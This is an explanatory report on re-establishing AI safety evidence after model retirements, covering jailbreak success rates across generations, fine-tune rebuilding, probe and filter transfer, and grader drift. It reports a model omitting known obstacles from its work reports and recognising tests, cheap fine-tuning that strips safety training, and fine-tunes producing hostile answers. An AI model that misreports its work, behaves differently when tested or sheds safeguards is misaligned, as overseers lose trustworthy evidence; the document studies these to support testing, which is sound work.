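| Older model | Newer model | Attack success, first paper | Attack success, later paper |
|---|---|---|---|
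| GPT-4o | GPT-5 | 19% → 27% | 19.2% → 18.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9% → 19% | 10.7% → 11.3% |
| Pixtral 12B | Pixtral Large | 62% → 55% | 62.4% → 50.5% |
| Qwen VL Plus | Qwen Omni | 39% → 34% | 38.6% → 31.2% |

In the later paper, the increase disappears for OpenAI's models and almost disappears for Anthropic's, probably because the group of raters changed. Twelve people rated the newer models' English answers for the first paper. For the later one, the researchers kept only nine of them, to match the age and gender of the nine Spanish-speaking raters.

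The number of ratings in each paper is consistent with both papers using the same English answers. If they did, and counted successes the same way, the three omitted raters must have been much stricter than the other nine, calling about 54% of GPT-5's answers at least mildly harmful, compared with 18%. The choice of three raters would then have mattered more than the difference between GPT-4o and GPT-5.

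Neither set of results compares the models under identical conditions, because a separate panel of 17 people had rated the older ones. The later paper's abstract reports that attack success declined between generations, but it compares combined English and Spanish results for the newer models with English-only results for the older ones. On the English results alone, the decline is clear for Mistral and Alibaba, but their newer models may differ from the older ones in more than release date. Pixtral Large, for instance, is bigger than Pixtral 12B.

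The best-supported conclusion is that old safety scores are hard to reuse unless the same people or the same grader score the new answers and rescore some of the old ones. Otherwise, a new model can appear safer or more dangerous because the grading standard has changed.

### OpenAI's account of GPT-6.2 Astra

Developers can avoid some of these problems by running the same internal tests on each new version. OpenAI did this for GPT-6.2 Astra, which it released in November 2026. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety report, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the company's finding that the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend.

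But Mowshowitz also quotes a finding that the new model was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. An organisation that relies on those reports to decide when a human should step in might learn of a problem too late.

OpenAI described GPT-6 Astra as significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, but while working on GPT-6.2 it found that resistance had fallen. It then changed which high-risk requests the model would refuse, which Mowshowitz judges only partly solved the problem. This change would give the pharmacy a reason to test again, because it could affect how the model handles legitimate questions about overdoses.

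GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use, so the same score becomes weaker evidence. Suppose a new version recognised 60% of the pharmacy's 300 questions as test questions and always answered those safely. Only the other 120 answers would be informative, and if none were harmful, the upper limit on the rate of harmful answers would be 2.5% by the rule of three, instead of 1%.

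Mowshowitz goes further and argues that similar scores mean safety is falling behind, because he expects tests to become more misleading and the challenges harder as models improve. The argument is plausible, but it depends on how much GPT-6.2 Astra's behaviour changes when it recognises a test, which more frequent recognition alone doesn't establish.

### Stability within model families

Other evidence suggests that a model's general approach to refusing requests carries over to its successors. In a May 2026 audit, *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) tested 21 open models on four sets of prompts, measuring how often each model refused harmless requests and how often it gave unsafe answers to harmful ones.

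Model families differed widely. On one set of prompts, Llama-3-8B refused 11.12% of harmless requests and gave unsafe answers to 0.30% of harmful ones. DeepSeek-R1-7B refused 0.26% of harmless requests but gave unsafe answers to 29.71% of harmful ones.

Successive generations of one family were much more alike. On prompts about demographic groups, Llama models from Llama-2-7B to Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers less than 0.12% of the time, while the share of harmless prompts they refused rose from 6.62% to 8.61%. Qwen models refused few harmless prompts in every generation, and their rate of unsafe answers fell slightly. Al Hasan and Biswas conclude that, for the generations they tested, one version is reasonably representative of its family.

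This conclusion rests mainly on Llama and Qwen. With so few generations, the difference between the two families was not statistically significant for refusals of harmless prompts (*p* = 0.07) or for unsafe answers (*p* = 0.14). Al Hasan and Biswas caution that they can't tell from their data whether future generations will behave like past ones, which depends on whether developers keep the same training objectives.

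These findings concern averages, so a model family can keep almost the same refusal rate even if its newer versions refuse very different questions. Xu and Wu found this pattern on instruction tasks, a different kind of test. Between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the average score fell by only 2 points, but performance on 24% of the tasks became reliably better or worse.

A family can also keep its rank while its own rate changes. In the first set of results from Ford and colleagues, the order from safest to most vulnerable was Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and Mistral in both generations. Yet the measured rate for Anthropic's models doubled, which put Claude Sonnet 4.5 level with the older GPT-4o. The order also stayed the same when the raters changed, so it is a more dependable result than the size of any one change.

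Results also depend on the kind of test. Al Hasan and Biswas used fixed prompts, while some of Franco's attacks adapted to the model's responses. A new version might handle familiar harmful requests as well as the old one but still be easier for a determined attacker to manipulate.

The pharmacy chain could therefore use a model family's record to decide which successor to try first, but not to support its claim that at most 1% of answers are harmful. If a family's rate of harmful answers rose from 0.5% to 1.5%, the change would look very small compared with the range that Al Hasan and Biswas found across families, but the new version would exceed the chain's limit.

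## What happens to fine-tuned models

The pharmacy chain can try a successor to its assistant by changing one name in its code. Its triage model has no ready-made successor, because the chain made it by training a provider's base model on past enquiries. When the provider retires the base model, the chain has to rebuild the triage model and then show that the new version still sends urgent questions to a pharmacist.

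### What a fine-tune consists of

In supervised fine-tuning, the usual method, developers supply example inputs with correct responses, and a training program adjusts the model to make those responses more likely. The chain's examples might pair "My son swallowed six of these tablets" with the label "URGENT". The program can adjust all of the model's weights, which produces a complete new copy, or it can leave them unchanged and train a small add-on called an adapter.

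The best-known adapter method comes from *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021). A language model stores most of its weights in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA leaves a matrix *W* as it is and adds the product of two much thinner ones:

*W′* = *W* + *BA*

If *W* has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. If *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, the adapter needs 65,536 numbers for that matrix, 256 times fewer.

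Both kinds of fine-tune fit only one base model. If the successor's matrices have different dimensions, the sum *W* + *BA* isn't defined. Even if the dimensions match, the old adapter may not work, because a number's position in a matrix has no fixed meaning. Suppose unit 12 in some layer of the old model responds to signs of poisoning and unit 40 to questions about prices, and the adapter strengthens the connection from unit 12 to "URGENT". A separately trained successor might use these two units the other way round, and the old adapter would then send price questions to the pharmacist. Real models spread such features over many units, but the same problem arises.

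### The end of OpenAI's fine-tuning service

The obvious way to rebuild a fine-tuned model is to train the successor model on the same examples through the same service. OpenAI is about to remove this option. It closed its self-serve fine-tuning platform on 7 May 2026 to organisations that had never used it, and on 2 July to those that had not run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI gave the remaining customers until 6 January 2027 to start new training jobs, but has since moved the deadline up to 15 December 2026, according to Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026).

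Existing fine-tuned models keep working until their base models shut down, which has already happened for several families. OpenAI set 23 October 2026 as the end date for fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4, GPT-4.1 nano, o4-mini and two older models. By mid-November it no longer listed them among its upcoming shutdowns. Customers had used o4-mini for reinforcement fine-tuning, in which a grader scores the model's answers during training. OpenAI had suggested using this method for tasks such as medical diagnosis.

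Fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini will stop working on 14 January 2027. OpenAI announced this on 14 October, giving customers 92 days' notice instead of the six months it promises for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) notes that the announcement gives no reason and that owners of these fine-tunes have no OpenAI base model left to retrain on. A customer who trains a new version of GPT-4.1 just before the December cutoff can use it for about a month.

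Customers could easily have misunderstood how the shutdown affected their fine-tuned models. In October, Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) found that OpenAI's deprecations page still had two entries from 2023 stating that retiring certain base models would not affect their fine-tunes. Those entries concerned earlier retirements, but a worried customer who searched the page for "fine-tuned" would have found them.

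Fine-tuned versions of the same models remain usable longer on Microsoft's Azure service than on OpenAI's, because Azure stops training before it ends use of the models already trained. The table compares the dates in Microsoft's schedule, as of June 2026, with OpenAI's current dates.

| Service | Base model | New training ends | Fine-tunes stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 15 December 2026 | 14 January 2027 |
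| Azure | GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini | 14 April 2027 or later | 14 October 2027 |
| Azure | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini | 1 April 2027 or later | 1 October 2027 |
| Azure | o4-mini | 16 April 2027 or later | 16 October 2027 |

In February, Microsoft planned to switch off fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o on 31 March 2027, but the June schedule moved this to six months later. The later training dates apply only to existing customers. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, which for GPT-4.1 was due on 14 October 2026. A chain that had used only OpenAI would therefore probably be too late to repeat its training on Azure.

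Other companies still offer fine-tuning. Tessl, a developer-tools company, reported in May 2026 that businesses could fine-tune Gemini through Google's cloud and Claude through Amazon Bedrock. With either one, the pharmacy would have to start again on an unrelated base model.

### Retraining on a different base

Kim's migration study suggests that retraining is more work than replacing a model's name. The median migration added 693 lines of code for fine-tuned applications and 6 for prompt-only ones. The 693 figure is imprecise because it comes from 62 migrations. Among the migrations that two human readers had confirmed, the medians for fine-tuned applications and two other complex types ranged from 224 to 411 lines. The extra work didn't make developers start sooner, as 65% of the fine-tuned applications migrated after the shutdown.

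If the pharmacy chain still has its past enquiries and their labels, it can fine-tune a new base model on them. It can also reuse its test questions and the pharmacists' decisions about which are urgent. The old scores apply only to the retired model, so the chain needs to test the new one.

A team that has lost its training data may still recover much of what the old fine-tune learned. *Trans-LoRA* (Wang, Ghosh and colleagues, 2024) generates artificial inputs, has the old fine-tuned model answer them, and trains a new adapter on those answers. A second model filters out inputs that don't resemble the original training data. In transfers within and between the Llama and Gemma families, the new adapters generally matched or exceeded the old ones on the tasks tested.

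The pharmacy could do something similar by running many unlabelled customer questions through its triage model and saving the labels, if the provider's terms allow it to train another model on them. It would have to do this before the shutdown. The rebuilt model would learn the old one's mistakes, so pharmacists should check a sample of the labels, especially those that mark a question as routine.

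### Transferring the change in weights

Sometimes developers can avoid retraining by calculating what the first round of training changed and adding that change to the newer base:

new fine-tune = new base + (old fine-tune − old base)

In *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*, Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) moved language-specific training from Llama 3.0 to Llama 3.1. Scores on a multilingual knowledge test rose by 4.7 percentage points in Malagasy and 15.5 in Turkish, without any further training.

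Their controlled experiments suggest that the method works best when the two base models are similar enough that models with weights part-way between them also perform well. This is plausible when a developer has made the new base by continuing to train the old one, but not when it has trained the new one from scratch. Customers also need access to all three sets of weights. OpenAI doesn't give them the weights of its GPT models or of fine-tunes made from them, so they can't use this method on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1.

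Better scores in Turkish are weak evidence of safety. The new base model may have learned different limits on what it will answer, and adding the old change could weaken them. The chain would have to test the combined model as thoroughly as a retrained one.

### Replacing the fine-tune with a prompt

Newer models may be able to do a task without fine-tuning even if older models needed it. In *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?*, Nori, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 worked examples similar to each question, had it reason step by step, and used the most common answer from several attempts. GPT-4 answered 90.2% of a set of US medical exam questions correctly, compared with 86.5% for Med-PaLM 2, a model that Google had fine-tuned for medicine.

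The evidence is more mixed for classification tasks such as triage. Bucher and Martini (2024) found that small fine-tuned models clearly outperformed larger ones, including GPT-4, at classifying texts, but they gave the larger models instructions without examples. *In-Context Learning with Long-Context Models* (Bertsch, Ivgi and colleagues, 2024) found that accuracy on many tasks with a large number of categories kept improving as labelled examples were added to the prompt, up to thousands of them. Fine-tuning needed more data than prompting but could overtake it when given enough. The pharmacy should therefore compare its old triage model with a prompt that includes many of its past enquiries, not with a one-paragraph instruction.

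For a safety assurance, a prompt has the clear advantage of leaving the weights unchanged, so the provider's published safety results at least concern the weights the chain is using, which was never true of its fine-tune. Those results still don't cover the chain's prompt or task, and the old triage scores don't carry over. The chain would also need another full test at the next retirement, although it could try its prompt on the new model within minutes.

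### Moving to an open model

The chain could instead fine-tune an open model and run it on its own or rented computers. *LoRA Land* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) trained adapters for 10 small open models on each of 31 tasks. The 310 resulting models scored, on average, 10 percentage points higher than GPT-4, which received no task-specific training. GPT-4 is now old, so the margin is weak evidence of how they would compare with today's best hosted models. But the result suggests that a small model with good training data can handle a narrow task such as triage.

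Moving to an open model would change the base model, so the chain would have to repeat all of its tests once. After that, no provider could retire the model. The results would remain valid as long as the chain kept the same weights, software, number format and sampling settings. The chain could also repeat an old test years later, for example after an accident, which customers of a retired hosted model can't do.

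In return, the chain would take over work that its provider used to do, such as keeping the servers secure and running any filters. It would also have to notice when the model is out of date. The model may misjudge questions about a new medicine whose name it has never seen, even if its test scores on older medicines stay perfect.

### Why retraining does not restore the assurance

Fine-tuning examples teach only the behaviour they demonstrate, and the rest comes from the base model. For example, if none of the chain's past enquiries mention a particular recreational drug, the old triage model may have marked questions about it as urgent only because its base model was cautious about drugs. Fine-tuning a different base model on the same examples could produce a model that treats those questions as routine. Both versions might score equally well on a test made from past enquiries.

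Fine-tuning can also weaken behaviour that the base model's developer trained into it. The classic demonstration is *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023). The researchers removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with only ten harmful training examples, at a cost of less than $0.20. They also fine-tuned two models on Alpaca, a widely used set of ordinary instructions and answers. GPT-4 then graded the models' answers to 330 harmful requests on a scale from 1 to 5. After fine-tuning, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama-2-7B-Chat.

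Both of those models are now old, but later studies have found related effects in newer ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code without warning the user. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans. GPT-4o did this about 20% of the time on a small set of selected questions, and the newer GPT-4.1 did it about 50% of the time. Insecure code is not harmless training data, so the study is a poor guide to how often a pharmacy's fine-tune would go wrong, but it shows that a newer base model can react much more strongly to the same examples.

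One explanation for such differences is the data the developer used for the base model's safety training. In *Why LLM Safety Guardrails Collapse After Fine-tuning* (2025), Hsiung, Pang and colleagues found that fine-tuning weakened safety training more when the two used very similar examples. A pharmacy can't check this for a closed model, because providers don't publish their safety training data.

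Safety after fine-tuning also depends on the training settings, which developers can control. In *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, Minseon Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025) reduced unsafe answers after fine-tuning from 16% to about 5% by choosing better settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), without hurting performance on the intended task. Some loss of safety is therefore avoidable, but a model rebuilt with different settings could be safer or less safe than the original.

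These experiments mostly measured answers to harmful requests, which matter less for a model that only outputs "URGENT" or "ROUTINE". For the triage model, the greater danger is a missed emergency. Suppose 300 of the chain's 10,000 weekly questions are urgent. If the old model caught 99% of them and the rebuilt one catches 97%, the number missed rises from three a week to nine. Overall accuracy would not fall if the rebuilt model also sent six fewer routine questions to the pharmacist by mistake. The chain should therefore set a separate requirement for urgent questions.

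### What to keep before the shutdown

To compare a rebuilt fine-tune with the original, the chain needs several records from before the retirement:

- The training examples and their labels, with a note of which questions the staff set aside for testing. If test questions slip into the new training data, the rebuilt model will look better than it is.
- The training settings, such as the number of passes through the data and the learning rate. OpenAI's *Fine Tuning* lets customers leave these on "auto", so the chain should record the values that the service actually used, wherever it reports them.
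- The system prompt and the exact format of the messages, both in training and in live use.
- The test questions, the pharmacists' correct labels and the rules by which they chose them.
- The old model's answers to every test question, preferably several for each, and to a sample of recent customer questions.

The chain should store these records itself. OpenAI's Evals platform, where customers could keep and run their tests, became read-only on 31 October 2026 and was due to close on 30 November, the same day OpenAI planned to shut down its store of reusable prompts. A customer who relied on both services could have lost the test and the prompt six weeks before losing the fine-tune.

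The old model's answers are the hardest of these records to replace. Pharmacists can label questions again, but nobody can run a retired model to get its answers. With only the old total score, the chain couldn't check the rebuilt model for negative flips, such as poisonings that the old model caught and the new one misses.

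## Monitors, filters and automated graders

Even with a rebuilt triage model, the pharmacy chain still relies on a content filter and an automated grader that it tested with the old models. Either can stop being valid if a provider replaces it or replaces the assistant whose answers it evaluates. If the assistant changes, the filter works as before, but its scores may no longer mean what they did when the chain chose the filter's settings.

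### A filter's threshold after a model change

Many filters are text classifiers, which score each answer for how harmful it appears and block those above a threshold. Suppose the scores of the assistant's harmful answers follow a normal distribution with a mean of 3.0 and a standard deviation of 1. Harmless answers have a mean of 0 and the same standard deviation. With the threshold at 1.72, the filter catches this share of harmful answers:

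Φ(3.0 − 1.72) = Φ(1.28) ≈ 90%

Here Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. The filter also blocks about 4% of harmless answers, because 1 − Φ(1.72) ≈ 0.04.

The provider then moves the assistant to a new snapshot that phrases bad advice more mildly, and the mean score of harmful answers falls to 2.2. The filter now catches only Φ(0.48), or about 68%, of them. The scores of harmless answers haven't changed, so the false-alarm rate stays at about 4%.

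The chain would get almost no warning. If 100 of its 10,000 weekly answers are harmful before filtering, the filter used to block about 513 answers a week, including 90 harmful ones. It now blocks about 491, including 68 harmful ones, so the number of harmful answers that reach customers has risen from 10 a week to 32. The weekly number of blocked answers has a standard deviation of about 22 from chance alone, so the drop would look ordinary.

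To discover this, staff would need harmful answers from the new assistant, which are rare. A random sample of 5,000 unfiltered answers would contain about 50, enough to reveal the problem because the filter would catch about 34 of them instead of 45.

Lowering the threshold to 0.92 would restore the 90% catch rate, but the filter would then block about 18% of harmless answers, nearly 1,800 a week. No threshold can restore the original performance, because the new assistant's harmful answers score closer to its harmless ones. The chain would need a classifier that handles the new phrasing better.

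If the provider replaces the classifier instead, it can no longer rely on the threshold of 1.72, because the new classifier may use a different scale. A filter that reads only customers' questions is less affected by a change of assistant, since customers will probably keep asking similar questions.

### Why a probe belongs to one model

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes text. A linear probe calculates a weighted sum:

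score = *w* · *x* + *b*

Here *x* is the list of activations at one layer, *w* is a list of weights learned from labelled examples, and *b* is a constant. The weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, and the score measures how far *x* lies along it.

The pharmacy chain can't attach a probe to its hosted assistant because customers don't see the model's activations. Providers can, and *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (Bakker and Louizos, 2026) points out that some already use probes to detect misuse of public services. The chain could also use a probe if it moved to an open model.

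A probe, like an adapter, is specific to its model because nothing in training fixes which direction will represent harmfulness. In principle, someone could rotate all of a model's activations and adjust its later weights to compensate. The model would give the same answers, but the old probe would read the wrong direction. With 4,096 activations, two random directions are almost perpendicular (the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√4,096, or 0.016), so the probe would pick up hardly any of the signal.

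A probe made for one model can fail on another that was trained separately. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same number of layers and the same number of activations in each layer, so a probe made for one will run on the other. When Bakker and Louizos tried this, the probes did no better than chance.

### Probes on a model's own successors

A model made by further training an older one starts with the older model's weights, so an old probe has a better chance of working on it. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested this with four base models from the Llama and Qwen families. He trained probes to recognise harmful requests using XSTest, a set of 450 prompts. Many of its safe prompts contain alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?"

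Tsatsos then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its base model: the developer's own chat model and a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by training the base on 800,000 examples. The direction separating safe from unsafe prompts had rotated by 17° to 35°, but the probes' AUC (the chance that a harmful prompt scores higher than a harmless one) changed by only −0.011 to +0.027. On a second set of prompts, OR-Bench, it changed by −0.015 to +0.053.

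Geometry partly explains why such large rotations reduced the probes' performance so little. If scores are normally distributed, a rotation by *θ* shrinks the separation between the two groups to cos *θ* times its original size. A 30° rotation leaves 87% of the separation, which would lower an AUC of 0.92 only to about 0.89. The probes on DeepSeek's models did slightly better than this calculation predicts.

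A probe's old threshold can stop working even when its AUC is stable. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts on the base models and 38% to 68% on DeepSeek's models. An operator who checked only the AUC could keep the probe and then face many more false alarms.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, reached a much more pessimistic conclusion by simulating updates. They trained classifiers on embeddings, the lists of numbers a model produces to represent a text, and then added noise to the embeddings to imitate a new version of the model. The classifiers' AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing.

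The abstract's estimate that this noise rotates embeddings by about 1° seems far too low for the random-noise version of the experiment. Noise of 0.02 in each of 896 dimensions has a total length of about 0.02 × √896, or 0.6. Since the embeddings have length 1, the noise would rotate them by about 31°. In Tsatsos's study, DeepSeek's training rotated individual activations by roughly 16° to 38° with little effect on the AUC. Real training probably changes activations in a more orderly way than random noise, and Sahoo and colleagues caution that real updates may behave differently.

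A monitor's own confidence is a poor guide to whether it still works. The failing classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors were made with high confidence.

### Moving probes between unrelated models

Researchers have also found ways to move a probe between models that share no weights. Bakker and Louizos describe each activation by its angles to the activations of several hundred shared texts, called anchors. Every model can process the same anchors, so the angles can be compared across models even if the activations can't be compared directly. In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) instead used 600 unlabelled sentences to calculate a rotation from one model's activations to another's, and applied that rotation to the probe. They tested all 30 pairings of six open models.

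The table compares transferred probes with probes that the researchers trained directly on the new model.

| Study | What the probe detects | AUC, trained on new model | AUC, transferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsatsos | Harmful requests, base to reasoning model | 0.88–0.96 | 0.88–0.94 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Unsafe answers, BeaverTails prompts | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Bakker and Louizos | Unsafe answers, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.88 | 0.84 |
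| Bakker and Louizos | Correct mathematics, GPT-OSS-20B | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Alpman and Altun | Harmful requests | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Alpman and Altun | Sycophancy | 0.78 | 0.71 |

Transfer worked best for properties of the prompt, such as whether a request is harmful. Sycophancy is harder because it depends on the model. Alpman and Altun labeled whether a particular model changed its answer to match the user's opinion, and different models often changed their answers on different prompts. A probe can therefore be wrong simply because the new model behaves differently.

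GPT-OSS-20B shows the main danger of relying on transfer. A probe trained directly on its activations scored 0.79, so they did contain information about whether its mathematics was correct, but the transferred probe was almost useless. Both methods are attractive because they need no labelled examples from the new model, but without those examples an operator can't tell whether the transfer worked.

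Thresholds also need to be set on fresh data. Alpman and Altun set the threshold for transferred probes to give 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from another dataset, but it gave 31% on XSTest's safe prompts. Probes trained directly on the new model gave 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of data. When they set the threshold on XSTest's own safe prompts, false alarms were close to 5% and the transferred probes caught 81% of unsafe prompts, compared with 86% for directly trained ones. They recommend retraining the probe whenever the original labelled texts are available, because retraining takes little compute.

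### When the grader changes

*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) measured how much scores move when only the grader changes. Old and new versions of several graders scored the same research proposals. The table gives the shift in the average score, in standard deviations.

| Old and new grader | 48 selected proposals | Larger set |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.31 more lenient | 0.33 more lenient |
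| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.30 stricter | 0.11 stricter (could be chance) |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.65 more lenient | 0.45 more lenient |
| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.5 | 0.45 stricter | 0.73 stricter |
| DeepSeek flash → pro | 0.42 more lenient | Not tested |

Newer graders were not consistently stricter, so the pharmacy can't predict whether its scores will rise or fall. The average can also hide a worse problem, which is that a grader may give nearly every answer the same score. The new Mistral version did this for 93% of the larger set, although its written comments were still specific to each proposal. A pharmacy chain that used it could receive plausible reports with scores that barely distinguished good answers from bad.

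Newer graders are not reliably more accurate. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), three successive updates to MiniMax's M2 model brought no statistically significant improvement in choosing the better of two answers on any of three datasets. Even the latest version changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the researchers swapped the order of the answers.

Keeping one snapshot as the grader removes only part of the variation. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) used a fixed version of GPT-4.1 at temperature 0 to compare two models' answers to 500 prompts. Some verdicts changed when she repeated the same test. Telling the grader to prioritise accuracy changed the outcome on a further 6.7% of prompts, although the total score barely changed. The pharmacy should therefore store its grading instructions with its results and run the grader more than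 once, particularly if it plans to act on individual verdicts.

### Linking old and new scores

To separate a change in the grader from a change in the assistant, the chain can have the new grader score archived answers that the old one has already scored. Suppose the old grader gave the old assistant's answers an average of 8.0 out of 10, and the new grader gives the new assistant 7.6. The assistant seems to have become worse. But when the new grader scores the old assistant's archived answers, it gives them only 7.3:

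effect of the new assistant = 7.6 − 7.3 = +0.3

effect of the new grader = 7.3 − 8.0 = −0.7

The assistant has improved, as measured on the new grader's scale. This comparison doesn't require the old grader, as long as the chain contains both the answers and their scores.

The chain can also translate a pass mark from the old scale to the new one by matching the average and the spread of the archived scores:

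new score = 7.3 + (*s*₂/*s*₁) × (old score − 8.0)

Here *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the archived answers' scores under the old and new graders. If *s*₂ is 1.5 times *s*₁, an old pass mark of 6.0 becomes 4.3.

This linking works only if both graders rank the answers in much the same order. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on weak proposals but more lenient on strong ones, so no single adjustment to the average could correct both. For both Gemma and Qwen, a linear formula removed less than 8% of the variation in how individual scores had shifted. Zhang and Yang therefore recommend linking only when the scale has moved but the order has not. If the order has changed, they recommend rescoring everything with the new grader, and they advise against using a new grader that gives nearly every answer the same score.

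The archived answers should also resemble those the grader will see in use. For GPT-5.5, the shift measured on the 48 selected proposals was more than a third smaller than the shift on the larger set. The two versions placed 33% of proposals on opposite sides of a cut-off, and a correction based on those 48 still reduced this to 19%.

The pharmacy's original test used only two verdicts, harmless or harmful, so the chain can compare the old and new graders' verdicts directly. Suppose a new grader marks four of the 300 archived answers as harmful, although the old grader passed them all. Pharmacists should read those four. If the answers are harmful, the original 1% claim was never justified, because four failures in 300 give an upper limit of about 3%. If they are harmless, the new grader is stricter and will probably raise similar false alarms about the new assistant.

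### Telling grader drift from product drift

Some organisations continuously grade a sample of live answers with an automated grader. A falling score could mean that the product got worse or that the grader changed. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two by regularly mixing in a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. A change in the product can't affect these answers, so a lasting shift in the gap between the grader's scores and the human ones suggests that the grader has changed.

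Li tracks the gap with a running bet. It starts at 1 and, after each re-scored answer, is multiplied by

*e* = 1 + *λ* × (*q* − *g*)

where *g* is the current gap on a scale from 0 to 1, *q* is its average before monitoring began, and *λ* is the size of the stake. If the grader hasn't changed, the multiplier averages 1, so the bet has no tendency to grow. The probability that it ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, however often someone checks. This formula detects a grader that has become stricter, and a second bet with the sign reversed detects one that has become more lenient. Running several bets requires a higher alarm level.

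In Li's simulations, the common practice of repeating an ordinary significance test after every new score raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs in which nothing had changed. Li's method correctly attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs in which Gemini 3.5 Flash replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro. When Li made the grading instructions stricter instead, the method was right in 110 of 120 runs.

### When the graded model changes

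A grader can also become less accurate when the answers it grades change. Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, trained graders to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older, weaker models. On olympiad-style mathematics problems, every grader did worse with answers from newer, stronger models. Training on the newer answers consistently helped, and the resulting graders could still judge the older ones fairly well.

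Archived answers can't reveal this problem because they come from the old model. The pharmacy chain's grader could repeat all its old verdicts and still miss a new kind of mistake. The chain therefore also needs pharmacists to label some of the new assistant's answers, as explained in the discussion of testing a replacement model.

For some questions, the chain can grade answers without a model. *Your LLM Will Be Deprecated. What's Your Test Plan?*, a practitioner's blog post, describes a test of 193 multiple-choice questions in which a program compares the chosen letter with the correct one. Testing three models cost less than $25, and the scoring rule stays the same when a provider retires a model. Such a test could work well for checking whether the assistant knows a maximum dose, but it can't show whether the assistant would mention that dose in a written answer to a worried parent.

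### Withdrawn moderation and evaluation services

Providers have withdrawn monitoring and grading tools as well as the models those tools check. On 28 April 2025, OpenAI announced that it would shut down its `text-moderation` filters on 27 October and named `omni-moderation` as the replacement. The shutdown covered the numbered snapshot and both aliases, so customers could not keep the old filter by choosing a fixed version. A customer who had set their own threshold on the old scores would have had to recheck it against the new ones.

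OpenAI's Evals platform, which was due to close on 30 November 2026 after 180 days' notice, also included graders. OpenAI published instructions for moving to Promptfoo, another testing tool. Moving the questions and grading instructions preserves a test only if the same grading model is still available.

The closure of Perspective API will affect far more published research. Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary, has offered this free service since 2017 to score how toxic a text is. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will run until 31 December 2026, and the company will not offer direct help with migration. In *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) found 241 papers that used or studied the API, including 61 that used it to evaluate language models.

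Perspective's scores had already become hard to compare over time. Pozzobon and colleagues (2023), in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, found that the service had changed without a formal announcement to users. Hartmann and colleagues report that re-scoring one widely used set of prompts moved about 10,000 from toxic to non-toxic and 232 the other way, so the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Re-scoring the same answers from 37 language models also changed the models' ranking on a toxicity benchmark.

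Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets. Researchers who adopt another classifier can run it on the same texts and link its scale to Perspective's, even after the service closes. The link applies only to the version of Perspective that produced those scores, so it can't correct results from earlier versions. After 31 December, researchers also won't be able to check whether the link holds for text written by newer language models.

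## Safety cases after a change

When one of the pharmacy chain's models changes, only some of the chain's safety evidence still holds. To decide what to retest, the chain needs to know which evidence supports each safety claim. A well-organised safety case contains that information, and engineers in aviation, rail and nuclear power have developed methods for keeping safety cases correct as systems change.

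### The parts of a safety case

Kelly and McDermid's *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* (2001), which drew on discussions with safety engineers at Rolls-Royce, divides a safety case into four elements. The requirements are the safety objectives. The evidence comes from tests and analysis. The argument explains how the evidence shows that the system meets the requirements, and the context includes the assumptions behind that argument. Kelly and McDermid draw the argument as a tree, with a top claim, sub-claims beneath it and evidence at the ends of the branches.

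The case that the pharmacy chain wrote at launch contained little more than its 1% claim and the 300 clean answers. A fuller case for the whole app might look like this:

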